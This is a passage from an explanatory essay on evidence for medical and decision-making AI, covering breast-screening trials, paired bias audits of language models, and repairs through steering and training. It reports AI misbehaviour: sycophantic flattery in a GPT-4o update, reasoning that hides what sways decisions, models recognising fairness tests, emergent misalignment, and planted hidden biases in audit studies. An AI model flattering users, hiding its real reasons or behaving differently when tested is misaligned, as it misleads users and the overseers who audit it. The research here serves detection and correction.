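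A molecule also stays the same after approval, whereas developers often update software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a system that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. For cancers found between screening rounds, the two were almost identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. This update looks like an improvement, but it took a new test to find that out, just as an altered molecule would need new trials.

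Grote's main objection to London is that results are less likely to hold in new settings for AI than for drugs. If a drug trial includes the relevant kinds of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere, though philosophers of science dispute how often. An AI system may fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff use a different camera. Grote describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was too poor.

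A clinic that relied on the average performance of breast-screening AI could get a system much worse than it expected. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports an average score of about 0.89 for AI systems working alone. The score is the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen image with cancer above a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But the result in a new setting would probably fall between 0.73 and 0.96, the review's prediction interval, and neither the year of a study nor its design explains the variation.

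Grote gives a case where understanding the model might help. Several models that seemed to diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays were relying on features such as text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. An overseer who knows this can tell that the models will probably fail elsewhere, before any patient is harmed. But Grote also accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. A clinic can instead test the system on its own patients, repeat the test after each update and keep monitoring it in use, though this takes more work than checking a drug's label.

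Drugs and AI systems also differ in scope, as London anticipated. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and he wanted them to approve AI systems only for particular tasks on which the systems have been tested. That is practical for software that reads mammograms, but a general-purpose chatbot may answer questions about any disease, as well as tax and car repairs, and no trial could cover them all. London's argument therefore gives much more support to a claim that such a model is safe for one use than to a claim that it is safe in general.

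### Do doctors and patients need explanations anyway?

Berman Chan, another philosopher, replied in 2023 that London confuses two kinds of ignorance by comparing black boxes with lithium. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know why it works, but does know why it is a reasonable choice for this patient. The doctor can point to the diagnosis, the success rate in trials, and the ages of the participants. If a black box recommends a treatment, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

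Chan thinks this makes care less effective and less respectful. A patient who doesn't understand an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and one who doesn't know the reason for a treatment may give it up when side effects begin. Patients also need reasons in order to choose between, say, a longer life and a more comfortable one. Chan would still let doctors use a black box if they can confirm its answer independently, much as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestion, or if the patient is in such a desperate state that there is little to lose.

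The distinction is good but incomplete. Suppose a trial showed that patients live longer when doctors follow a certain system's recommendations. A doctor could then tell a patient how large the benefit was and what sort of people took part, which Chan considers enough for lithium. The doctor still couldn't say which of the patient's details affected the system's recommendation. No trial can answer the moral question of whether respecting patients requires telling them this, but researchers can measure whether patients abandon treatments that nobody can explain.

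*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* warns that doctors may ignore accurate black boxes. It cites evidence that people often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even a small mistake, especially when they find the algorithm opaque. Some pathologists in one study did not need an AI system to be very accurate, because they only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may also be avoidable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple, readable models can often match complex ones, particularly on data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as blood pressure or age.

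*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of a black-box model can make doctors and AI more accurate together. Grote is more doubtful. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, but they don't show doctors what to see there, and some barely change when researchers replace the trained model with an untrained one. In 2023, Grote knew of no study that had tested whether such explanations help medical professionals in realistic clinical conditions.

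None of this is a reason to abandon London's standard, because a trial can account for doctors' reactions. Researchers can randomly assign patients to clinics or procedures that use a readable system, a black box or no AI, and compare their outcomes. If doctors ignore the black box, its results will be worse.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial comes close to what London recommended. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system, Transpara version 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers.

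In an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The difference was not quite statistically significant. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In a later analysis, the detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group than in the control group.

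Finding more cancers sounds like an obvious benefit, but some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. A more telling outcome is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Many of these are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

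| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI also caught a significantly larger share of cancers, and radiologists had less reading to do.

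This is good evidence for using that version of the system, in that role, in a screening programme like Sweden's, and nobody had to explain how the model arrived at its scores. But radiologists examined every mammogram themselves, so the trial provides little evidence about AI working alone. Chan could accept this use because the doctors could check the system's suggestions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* stresses that the increase in detection comes from one randomised trial, in one country, with one system. Interval cancers are still a surrogate outcome, although much closer to what patients care about than a score on old images, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

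### Microsoft's study of simulated cases

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* with more dramatic numbers. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. The panel starts with limited information, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as answers come back from a simulation that Microsoft built from past cases.

On 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated testing cost of the systems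 Microsoft compared it with.

The study shows that the system can find the right diagnosis in hard cases when the necessary information is available on request. This ability is impressive, and explaining how the model works would not make the evidence for it much stronger. The comparison with physicians is harder to interpret because they worked individually, whereas a hospital would often send such a patient to a specialist or a team. The journal publishes these cases because they are unusual, so we can infer little from the results about how often the system would alarm people who have nothing seriously wrong.

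Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a separate study in *Science* that came closer to practice. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI model the records of real emergency patients at three stages, from arrival to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care.

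For a drug, results like these would justify starting a trial in patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study will test whether the system can get the information it needs from a person who is frightened, forgetful or vague, which a simulation can't fully capture. But the study will still measure agreement about diagnoses. To learn whether patients do better when doctors use the system, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to doctors who use it or doctors who don't, then compare the patients' outcomes.

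## Can bias be detected from a model's decisions alone?

An overseer can run a paired test for bias by giving a model the same loan application under two different names. Any consistent difference between the decisions must come from the name. Doctors can't make this comparison for a drug, because they never see how the same patient fares both with it and without it.

### From résumés to language models

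Social scientists used paired tests on people long before anyone used them on language models. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they sent employers identical résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The study did not need employers to explain their decisions, and it would have been less convincing if it had relied on their explanations.

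*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) applied the same design to GPT-4 and six other models of its time. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them also recommended paying women slightly less. Auditors would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which gender the models favoured, depending on whether they tested only hiring or only pay.

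### McNemar's test

Suppose our bank takes 1,000 old applications and submits each one to the model twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The two decisions agree in 910 pairs. The model approves only the woman in 60 pairs and only the man in 30. Women's approval rate is therefore higher by (60 − 30)/1,000, or 3 percentage points.

This could be luck, since many models choose their outputs partly at random. McNemar's test deals with that possibility by ignoring the 910 pairs that agree and asking whether the other 90 lean too far in one direction. If the name made no systematic difference, each of the 90 would be like a coin toss. Ninety tosses give 45 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so 60 is roughly 3.2 standard deviations too many. The test statistic is the square of that figure, and there is a shortcut for calculating it:

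(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

A result at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 16 times in 10,000.

The test detects an effect only when decisions flip more often in one direction than the other. If the flips had split 45 to 45, the statistic would be zero, even though the name might have decided some of those cases. To check, the bank could submit each application twice under the same name and count how many decisions still flip.

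### A search for biases that nobody listed

Someone has to choose which attribute to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, handed that choice to a language model as part of an automated pipeline, which works in four steps:

1. **Propose attributes.** Software sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 examples and lists attributes that might sway a biased person. It does not see the tested model's answers.
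2. **Vary the inputs.** Another model writes two versions of each application, which should differ only in the attribute. A further model checks for unintended differences. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed attributes.
3. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides on both versions, and the pipeline applies McNemar's test. It starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages, dropping attributes that look unlikely to matter.
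4. **Check the stated reasons.** One more model reads the chain of thought. The pipeline discards an attribute if the tested model cites it as a reason in more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

An auditor who tests 100 irrelevant attributes at the usual threshold of 0.05 should expect about five false alarms. The pipeline therefore divides 0.05 by the number of attributes (the Bonferroni correction). Our bank's result, with a probability of about 0.0016, would barely pass if gender were one of 30 attributes (a threshold of 0.0017) and would fail if it were one of 100 (0.0005). Checking the results after every stage also makes false alarms more likely, so the pipeline requires much stronger evidence in the early stages.

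Arcuschin and colleagues ran it on seven models from 2025: Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the influences that the models mostly left out of their reasoning, with effects in percentage points:

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured racial or ethnic minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | Spanish skills (1 model, 4.0) |
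| Loans | 2,500 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | Good English (3 models, 2.1–4.8), formal tone (2 models, 3.3–4.4), minority religion (1 model, 3.7) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 | None |

Earlier researchers had manually found the gender and race effects in hiring. The effects of Spanish, good English and formal tone were new, and an auditor working from a standard list of protected groups would probably have missed them.

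To test how reliable the pipeline was, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular attributes and to keep this out of its reasoning. The pipeline caught 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. This is good evidence that black-box tests can show that a bias is present. Failing to find a bias is weaker evidence that there is none, because with one or two thousand pairs and a strict threshold, the test will usually catch only gaps of about 4 to 5 points or more. In five runs on the loan task, the pipeline found a gender bias in Gemma 3 12B every time but found the effect of good English only four times.

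### What the written reasons left out

Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing too much debt for the applicant's income, and approved the other after concluding that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither response cited religion. Across 2,500 such pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

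Another pair published by Arcuschin and colleagues involves a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the loan and described the income as implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same income as strong. Either response looks reasonable by itself, because the salary is surprising for a janitor but would cover the payments. An overseer who read only one response, however carefully, would have no way of knowing that the other existed.

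Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed the applicant's likely race or gender, so the fourth step removed many attributes from its results. In admissions, the pipeline reported no unstated biases for Grok, but Grok's decisions may still have been unfair. An auditor looking for every bias, stated or not, would need to skip that step.

Looking for bias in the reasoning itself doesn't help much either. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) scored the reasoning and answers of five open models for 11 kinds of bias. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was below 0.6 in most cases.

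### Why the inputs have to be realistic

In early paired tests of language models, gaps between demographic groups mostly disappeared when the prompt told the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this for simple hiring prompts, then made the prompts more realistic by adding the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

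Interview rates again differed by up to 12 percentage points, although the prompts still told the models not to discriminate. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed it.

Small changes had unexpected effects. When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

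So the simple tests were accurate for simple prompts, but companies don't use prompts that simple. A realistic test for our bank has to include the live system's instructions and lending targets as well as real applications.

More recent models show less bias on bare prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. For shortlisting, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. But their prompts contained no company details, so the results don't show whether the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found would reappear in these models.

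Evaluation awareness is a problem for some of these tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the same application four times, under names associated with four different races, the models ranked all four equally. When asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness test 89% of the time. They never volunteered that description when they saw a single application. This is a reason to test one application at a time, which is how the bank would assess them anyway. The equal rankings are also hard to interpret, because the models gave equal rankings to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood.

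A careless experimental design can create the appearance of bias. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, Black names seemed to lower the rating by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. A scheduling error had attached Black names to weaker applications, and the difference disappeared once both groups had the same applications.

### Changing the wrong attribute

Even a realistic test can miss a bias if the auditor changes the wrong part of the input. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Switching the stated gender between "male" and "female" changed the average probability of a bad rating by only 0.7 points.

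They then looked inside the model and used sentences full of gendered language to find a direction in the activations that ran from masculine to feminine. They removed the gender from each application, pushed the activations different distances along that direction, and measured how the rating changed. The effect was 5.1 points in favour of women. Finally, they returned to black-box testing, using first names that belong almost exclusively to men or to women. The gap was now 4.3 points, so black-box testing could detect the bias, but changing one word in a form had not been enough to reveal it.

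Here, internal evidence gave the auditors a good reason to try a different black-box test, which showed that the bias could affect real applicants. The second test was important because, as with Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage model, intervening on activations shows only what could sway a decision. In another experiment, Cyberey and colleagues had the same model decide whether to convict defendants from a short statement. Pushing the activations towards "Black" raised the conviction rate by about 3 points, while describing the speaker as Black lowered it by 14 points and giving the statement in African American English lowered it by 1. A defendant's file could contain either of the last two cues, but a defendant cannot directly change the model's activations.

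### Detecting a bias and repairing it

Everything that Karvonen and Marks learned about the gaps themselves came from black-box tests. To remove the gaps, however, they went inside the model, since instructions had failed. Their edit has four steps, which they apply separately to race and gender:

1. Run the model on artificial decision scenarios whose subjects differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
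2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. Divide each number in the result by its usual spread, so that a few very large activations don't dominate, then scale the whole list to length one. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Find each group's average position along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation vector *v* to that midpoint: *v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*.

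The product *v·u* is the vector's position along the direction. Suppose the average for White candidates is 2 and the average for Black candidates is 6, so the midpoint is 4. A vector at 5.5 moves back by 1.5, and a vector at 1.8 moves forward by 2.2. Both end up at 4, so later layers receive the same value along that direction for both. The rest of each vector stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's membership of a college alumni group, such as one for Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Deleting the candidate's name would not have removed that clue. The edit's success here is impressive because the researchers had found the direction using artificial scenarios, without using résumés or colleges.

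The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks tried the method only on open models, because it requires access to the activations. A company that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to make the edit.

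The researchers can reduce the bias, but they understand only a small part of what causes it. They know that information along the direction contributes to the gap, because the gap shrinks when they remove it. The college result suggests that the direction represents race fairly generally, and not just a list of names. But they don't know why a page about company culture makes the model favour Black candidates, and their one guess about it turned out to be wrong. They also haven't traced how the information gets from the résumé to the decision. The evidence that the repair works comes from the same paired tests that revealed the bias, which look only at the model's decisions. This result doesn't show whether other faults can be repaired in the same way.

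### When internal tools help an audit

In the studies so far, auditors mostly knew which attributes they wanted to test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, studied auditing without that knowledge. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. The bias took hold in 163 versions. An AI auditor, Gemma 4 31B, investigated each version without knowing what the bias was or whether there was one.

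The auditor started with ten of the model's answers and could ask the model further questions, including about clinical cases the auditor made up. In some runs, the auditor also had one of three tools that worked on the model's activations. The first pushed the activations towards "honesty" and showed the changed reply. The second, a Jacobian lens, showed which words the activations made the model more likely to produce. The third listed active features from a sparse autoencoder. A judge scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

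With black-box access alone, the auditor did best on the race bias and worst on the age bias. The models' written reasoning seems to explain much of this difference. Among biased answers, the reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age only 9%. Chain of thought can therefore help an auditor a lot, but it can't be counted on to reveal any particular bias.

All three internal tools improved the auditor's results on race, where it needed the least help, but honesty steering made them worse on age, where it needed the most. In one case the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug not in the patient's file. The auditor pursued a suspected link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age. In a more successful case, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor correctly concluded that the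 model was giving Asian patients too little medicine.

But the age bias was large. Wang and colleagues counted it as planted only if the model chose the aggressive option in at least 60% of cases with a young patient and at most 30% of matched cases without one. A paired test on a few dozen cases would probably have exposed a gap of that size, if the auditor had tried changing the patient's age. The auditor also used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average when it had no internal tools. A systematic search through possible attributes, like the one in Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline, might have helped more than any internal tool.

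These were small models with artificial biases, and a better auditor might get more from the same tools. Still, the results fit with the credit-scoring experiment. Internal tools help an audit most when they suggest an attribute nobody has thought to test, or a stronger way to vary one already identified. Auditors can then check the suggestion with a paired test. Without that check, a misleading internal signal can distract them from the right question.

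### Fairness questions that no test can answer

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic effect of an attribute on decisions, and leave users to decide which effects are unfair. This is sensible because their results include hard cases. Most people would object to a bank that considers an applicant's religion, but they might disagree about one that prefers applications in good English. Good English may indicate a careful applicant, but preferring it may simply penalise immigrants. In medicine, age and sex are often good reasons to treat patients differently, so an effect found by a paired test may reflect competent care.

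Testing for bias also requires deciding what should be equal. Suppose the bank's model approves everyone above a certain income. It passes every paired test on names, because changing the name never changes the decision. But if 60% of applicants from one group earn enough and only 40% from another do, the approval rates differ by 20 points. Whether the model is fair then depends on whether fairness means treating identical applications identically or approving groups at similar rates. The law settles some of these disputes, but not always the same way in different places.

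Another question is how large a gap is tolerable. A gap of three percentage points amounts to 3,000 approvals over 100,000 applications. Many of the gaps in these studies favoured groups that employers and lenders have often treated badly. Some people will regard that as a fault to remove, and others as partial compensation for disadvantages elsewhere.

Access to the model's activations wouldn't resolve any of this because, as Krishnan argued, explaining what caused a decision does not justify it.

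## Can faults be corrected without knowing their internal cause?

Karvonen and Marks removed most of the racial and gender gaps from several models without learning why a page about company culture had produced them. Other faults may allow similar repairs. Correcting a fault takes four steps, and insight into the model may matter more for some than for others:

1. Notice the fault.
2. Find its cause.
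3. Change the system.
4. Check that the change removed the fault and broke nothing else.

Suppose our bank's loan model wrongly refuses people who are paid weekly. The model may treat a weekly wage as a monthly one, its training data may have contained hardly any weekly-paid borrowers, or a computation in its middle layers may go wrong. All of these explanations could be true at once, and each suggests a different repair. The bank could convert wages to monthly figures before passing them to the model, retrain the model on more varied examples, or edit its activations, and only the last of these requires looking inside the model.

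### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread user reports of sycophancy, including cases where the model supported delusions.

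OpenAI was able to correct a model's sycophancy in April 2025 without knowing what was happening in the model's activations. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response. User feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

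OpenAI looked for a cause in its training records. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The update combined changes that had looked good separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Retraining the model with and without the thumbs signal would test that explanation, but the rollback worked whether or not it was right.

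The more serious failure was that OpenAI didn't catch the fault before launch. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. User approval was a surrogate endpoint, like the extra heartbeats in the arrhythmia trial, and it was a poor one for sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery.

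A better black-box test could have caught the problem. For example, a tester could submit the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compare the verdicts. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

A rollback needs an earlier version without the fault, discards whatever the update improved, and doesn't stop the next update from bringing the fault back. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI therefore also promised changes to training and system prompts. Choosing those changes well requires some idea of the cause, though not necessarily of the internal mechanism.

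### Missed emergencies in patients' messages

If every version of a model has the fault, developers can't fix it by returning to an earlier version. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal evidence can help in that situation. They gave two small models 400 messages about patients and asked whether each contained a danger that required action, such as an overdose, a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. A physician wrote 200 of the messages, 132 of them dangerous. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 were dangerous. Physicians decided the correct answers.

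Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, caught 65 of the 144 dangers, or 45%. Steerling-8B, designed to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, caught 51, or 35%. But a probe trained on Qwen's activations distinguished dangerous messages from harmless ones with a score of 0.982 on the ranking measure used for the breast-screening systems. Basu and colleagues subtracted 45% from 98% and described the difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

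That figure is too high, because the subtraction mixes two different measures. A model could rank every message perfectly and still catch few dangers if it warned only in extreme cases. The researchers also identified warnings by keywords, which missed answers that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. With better keywords, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73% and the gap shrank to 25 points.

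The probe's score may also overstate how much relevant information the model has. The physician wrote 92% of the dangerous messages but only 27% of the harmless ones, so a classifier that only recognised the physician's writing would score about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 at the first layer, where Qwen has done very little processing, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the wording of the messages. Qwen probably does fail to act on some information it has, but this experiment doesn't establish how much.

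Basu and colleagues then used four methods to try to correct the missed dangers while the models ran:

- **Concept steering.** They set 20 of Steerling's danger-related concepts to chosen values.
- **Sparse autoencoder steering.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer, found 3,695 features associated with danger, and held the top 20 at the levels typical of dangers that Qwen had caught.
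- **Activation patching.** They used a logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into likely next words, to find the layer where caught and missed dangers differed most. There they pushed the activations from the average for missed dangers towards the average for caught ones.
- **A "truthfulness separator vector".** They made the same kind of push one layer later, where the probe had worked best.

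The table gives the result for each method at its most successful setting, with a control for concept steering:

| Method | Missed dangers corrected | Caught dangers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Same, with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness separator vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

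Concept steering did more harm than good. Its most successful setting switched the danger concepts off, although one would expect strengthening them to help, and switching off random concepts corrected even more cases. The corrections therefore probably came from disturbing the model in general. Nearly all of Steerling's concepts had activations close to zero, so the model's answers may hardly have depended on them. Editing concepts can work when the output does depend on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) cites a model for grading arthritis from knee X-rays that became significantly more accurate when experts edited its concepts.

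The autoencoder result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues had to train their own autoencoder on about 63,000 tokens, whereas developers of the large public ones use hundreds of millions or more. On average, 1,455 of the autoencoder's features were active on each token, which is a lot for a tool meant to pick out a few meaningful ones.

The separator vector did best but left 60 of the 79 missed dangers uncorrected. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected five cases and lost five, no better than a push in a random direction. At half strength, a random push corrected three cases and lost nine, while the vector had a net gain of ten, so the vector probably carries useful information. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random push at full strength. They also reported results only for the dangerous messages, so we don't know how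 many harmless ones the steered model would have flagged. A clinic would need to know that before using the repair.

Basu and colleagues suggest a simpler use for the probe. A clinic could run it alongside the model and send any message it flags to a nurse. This would correct many of the clinic's errors without changing the model or requiring anyone to know why it misses emergencies.

### How steering compares with prompting and finetuning

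A developer who can rewrite the prompt or retrain the model also needs to know whether internal methods work better than those simpler options. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released in January 2025, compared these approaches on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The task was to make a model include a given concept in its answers, and it was repeated for hundreds of concepts. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any of them scored zero overall.

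Prompting scored highest, averaging about 0.9, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders scored below 0.2. In a separate test of recognising a concept in text, simple directions made by averaging activations also beat the autoencoders.

Later work brought steering closer to prompting. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov found in 2025 that researchers had often been steering with the wrong features, because a feature that responds to text about a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it. When they chose features by their effect on the output, steering with autoencoders worked two to three times better and came close to methods trained on labelled examples. The same year, Wu and colleagues published a better way to train steering vectors, which narrowed the gap with prompting. When the aim was to suppress a concept, users' attempts to override the suppression worked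 against a prompt but not against these vectors. Editing the activations may therefore suit a fault that users will try to bring back.

AxBench measures how well a method can add a concept, which is easier to define than repairing a fault. Lee and colleagues describe three problems with using internal features for repairs: changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several different features may seem to control the same behaviour. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

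### Repairs that began inside the model

The best cases for using internal evidence involve faults that training introduced by accident. If developers finetune a model on bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, it may start to give malicious answers about unrelated subjects, a fault known as emergent misalignment. In 2025 Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and others at OpenAI compared a model's sparse autoencoder features before and after such training. One feature that had become more active also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning this feature up made a normal model give malicious answers, and turning it down made a faulty model give fewer.

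This is good evidence for an internal cause, because the researchers intervened in both directions. But finetuning on a few hundred good examples also repaired the model, and a developer would probably have tried that without knowing about the feature. The feature was more useful for noticing the fault, because in some models it became more active before the researchers' tests detected any misbehaviour.

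Also in 2025, Helena Casademunt and colleagues identified directions in a model's activations related to the unwanted behaviour and removed them throughout finetuning, so that the model couldn't learn to rely on them. Malicious answers became about ten times rarer without any change to the training data. The alternative is to remove or replace the bad examples. That is simpler when someone can tell which examples are bad, but it doesn't help when the same examples teach both the skill the developer wants and the behaviour they don't.

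Internal evidence can also help to find the bad examples. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, for sycophancy, malice and making things up. They measured how much further each training answer lay along a direction than the answer the model would have given itself. Before any training, this measure predicted which datasets would make the trait worse. It also picked out harmful examples that a language model missed when it read the data. For instance, requests for romantic role-play tended to score high for sycophancy, and someone searching for flattery might well overlook them. The alternative is to train a model on each part of the data and test the results, which is slow and expensive.

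Chen and colleagues also found that pushing a model towards a bad trait during training left it with less of the trait afterwards, because the weights did not have to change as much. Other researchers have since achieved a similar effect without intervening inside the model. They told the model in the training prompts to show the bad behaviour, then left that instruction out when they used the model.

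Training-data attribution takes a more direct route from a faulty output to the examples that contributed to it. Barez and colleagues cover methods that search the training data for passages matching the output word for word, and methods based on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error on an example would change if each weight changed slightly. Suppose *g* is the gradient for a training example and *h* the gradient for the faulty output. If one training step on the example has size *η*, it changes the model's error on the faulty output by about

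−*η* (*g*·*h*)

If *g*·*h* is large and positive, the training step made the faulty output more likely. One method, TracIn, adds up *η* (*g*·*h*) over saved stages of training and ranks the training examples by the total. TracIn requires the weights, so it counts as internal evidence, but it doesn't explain any mechanism.

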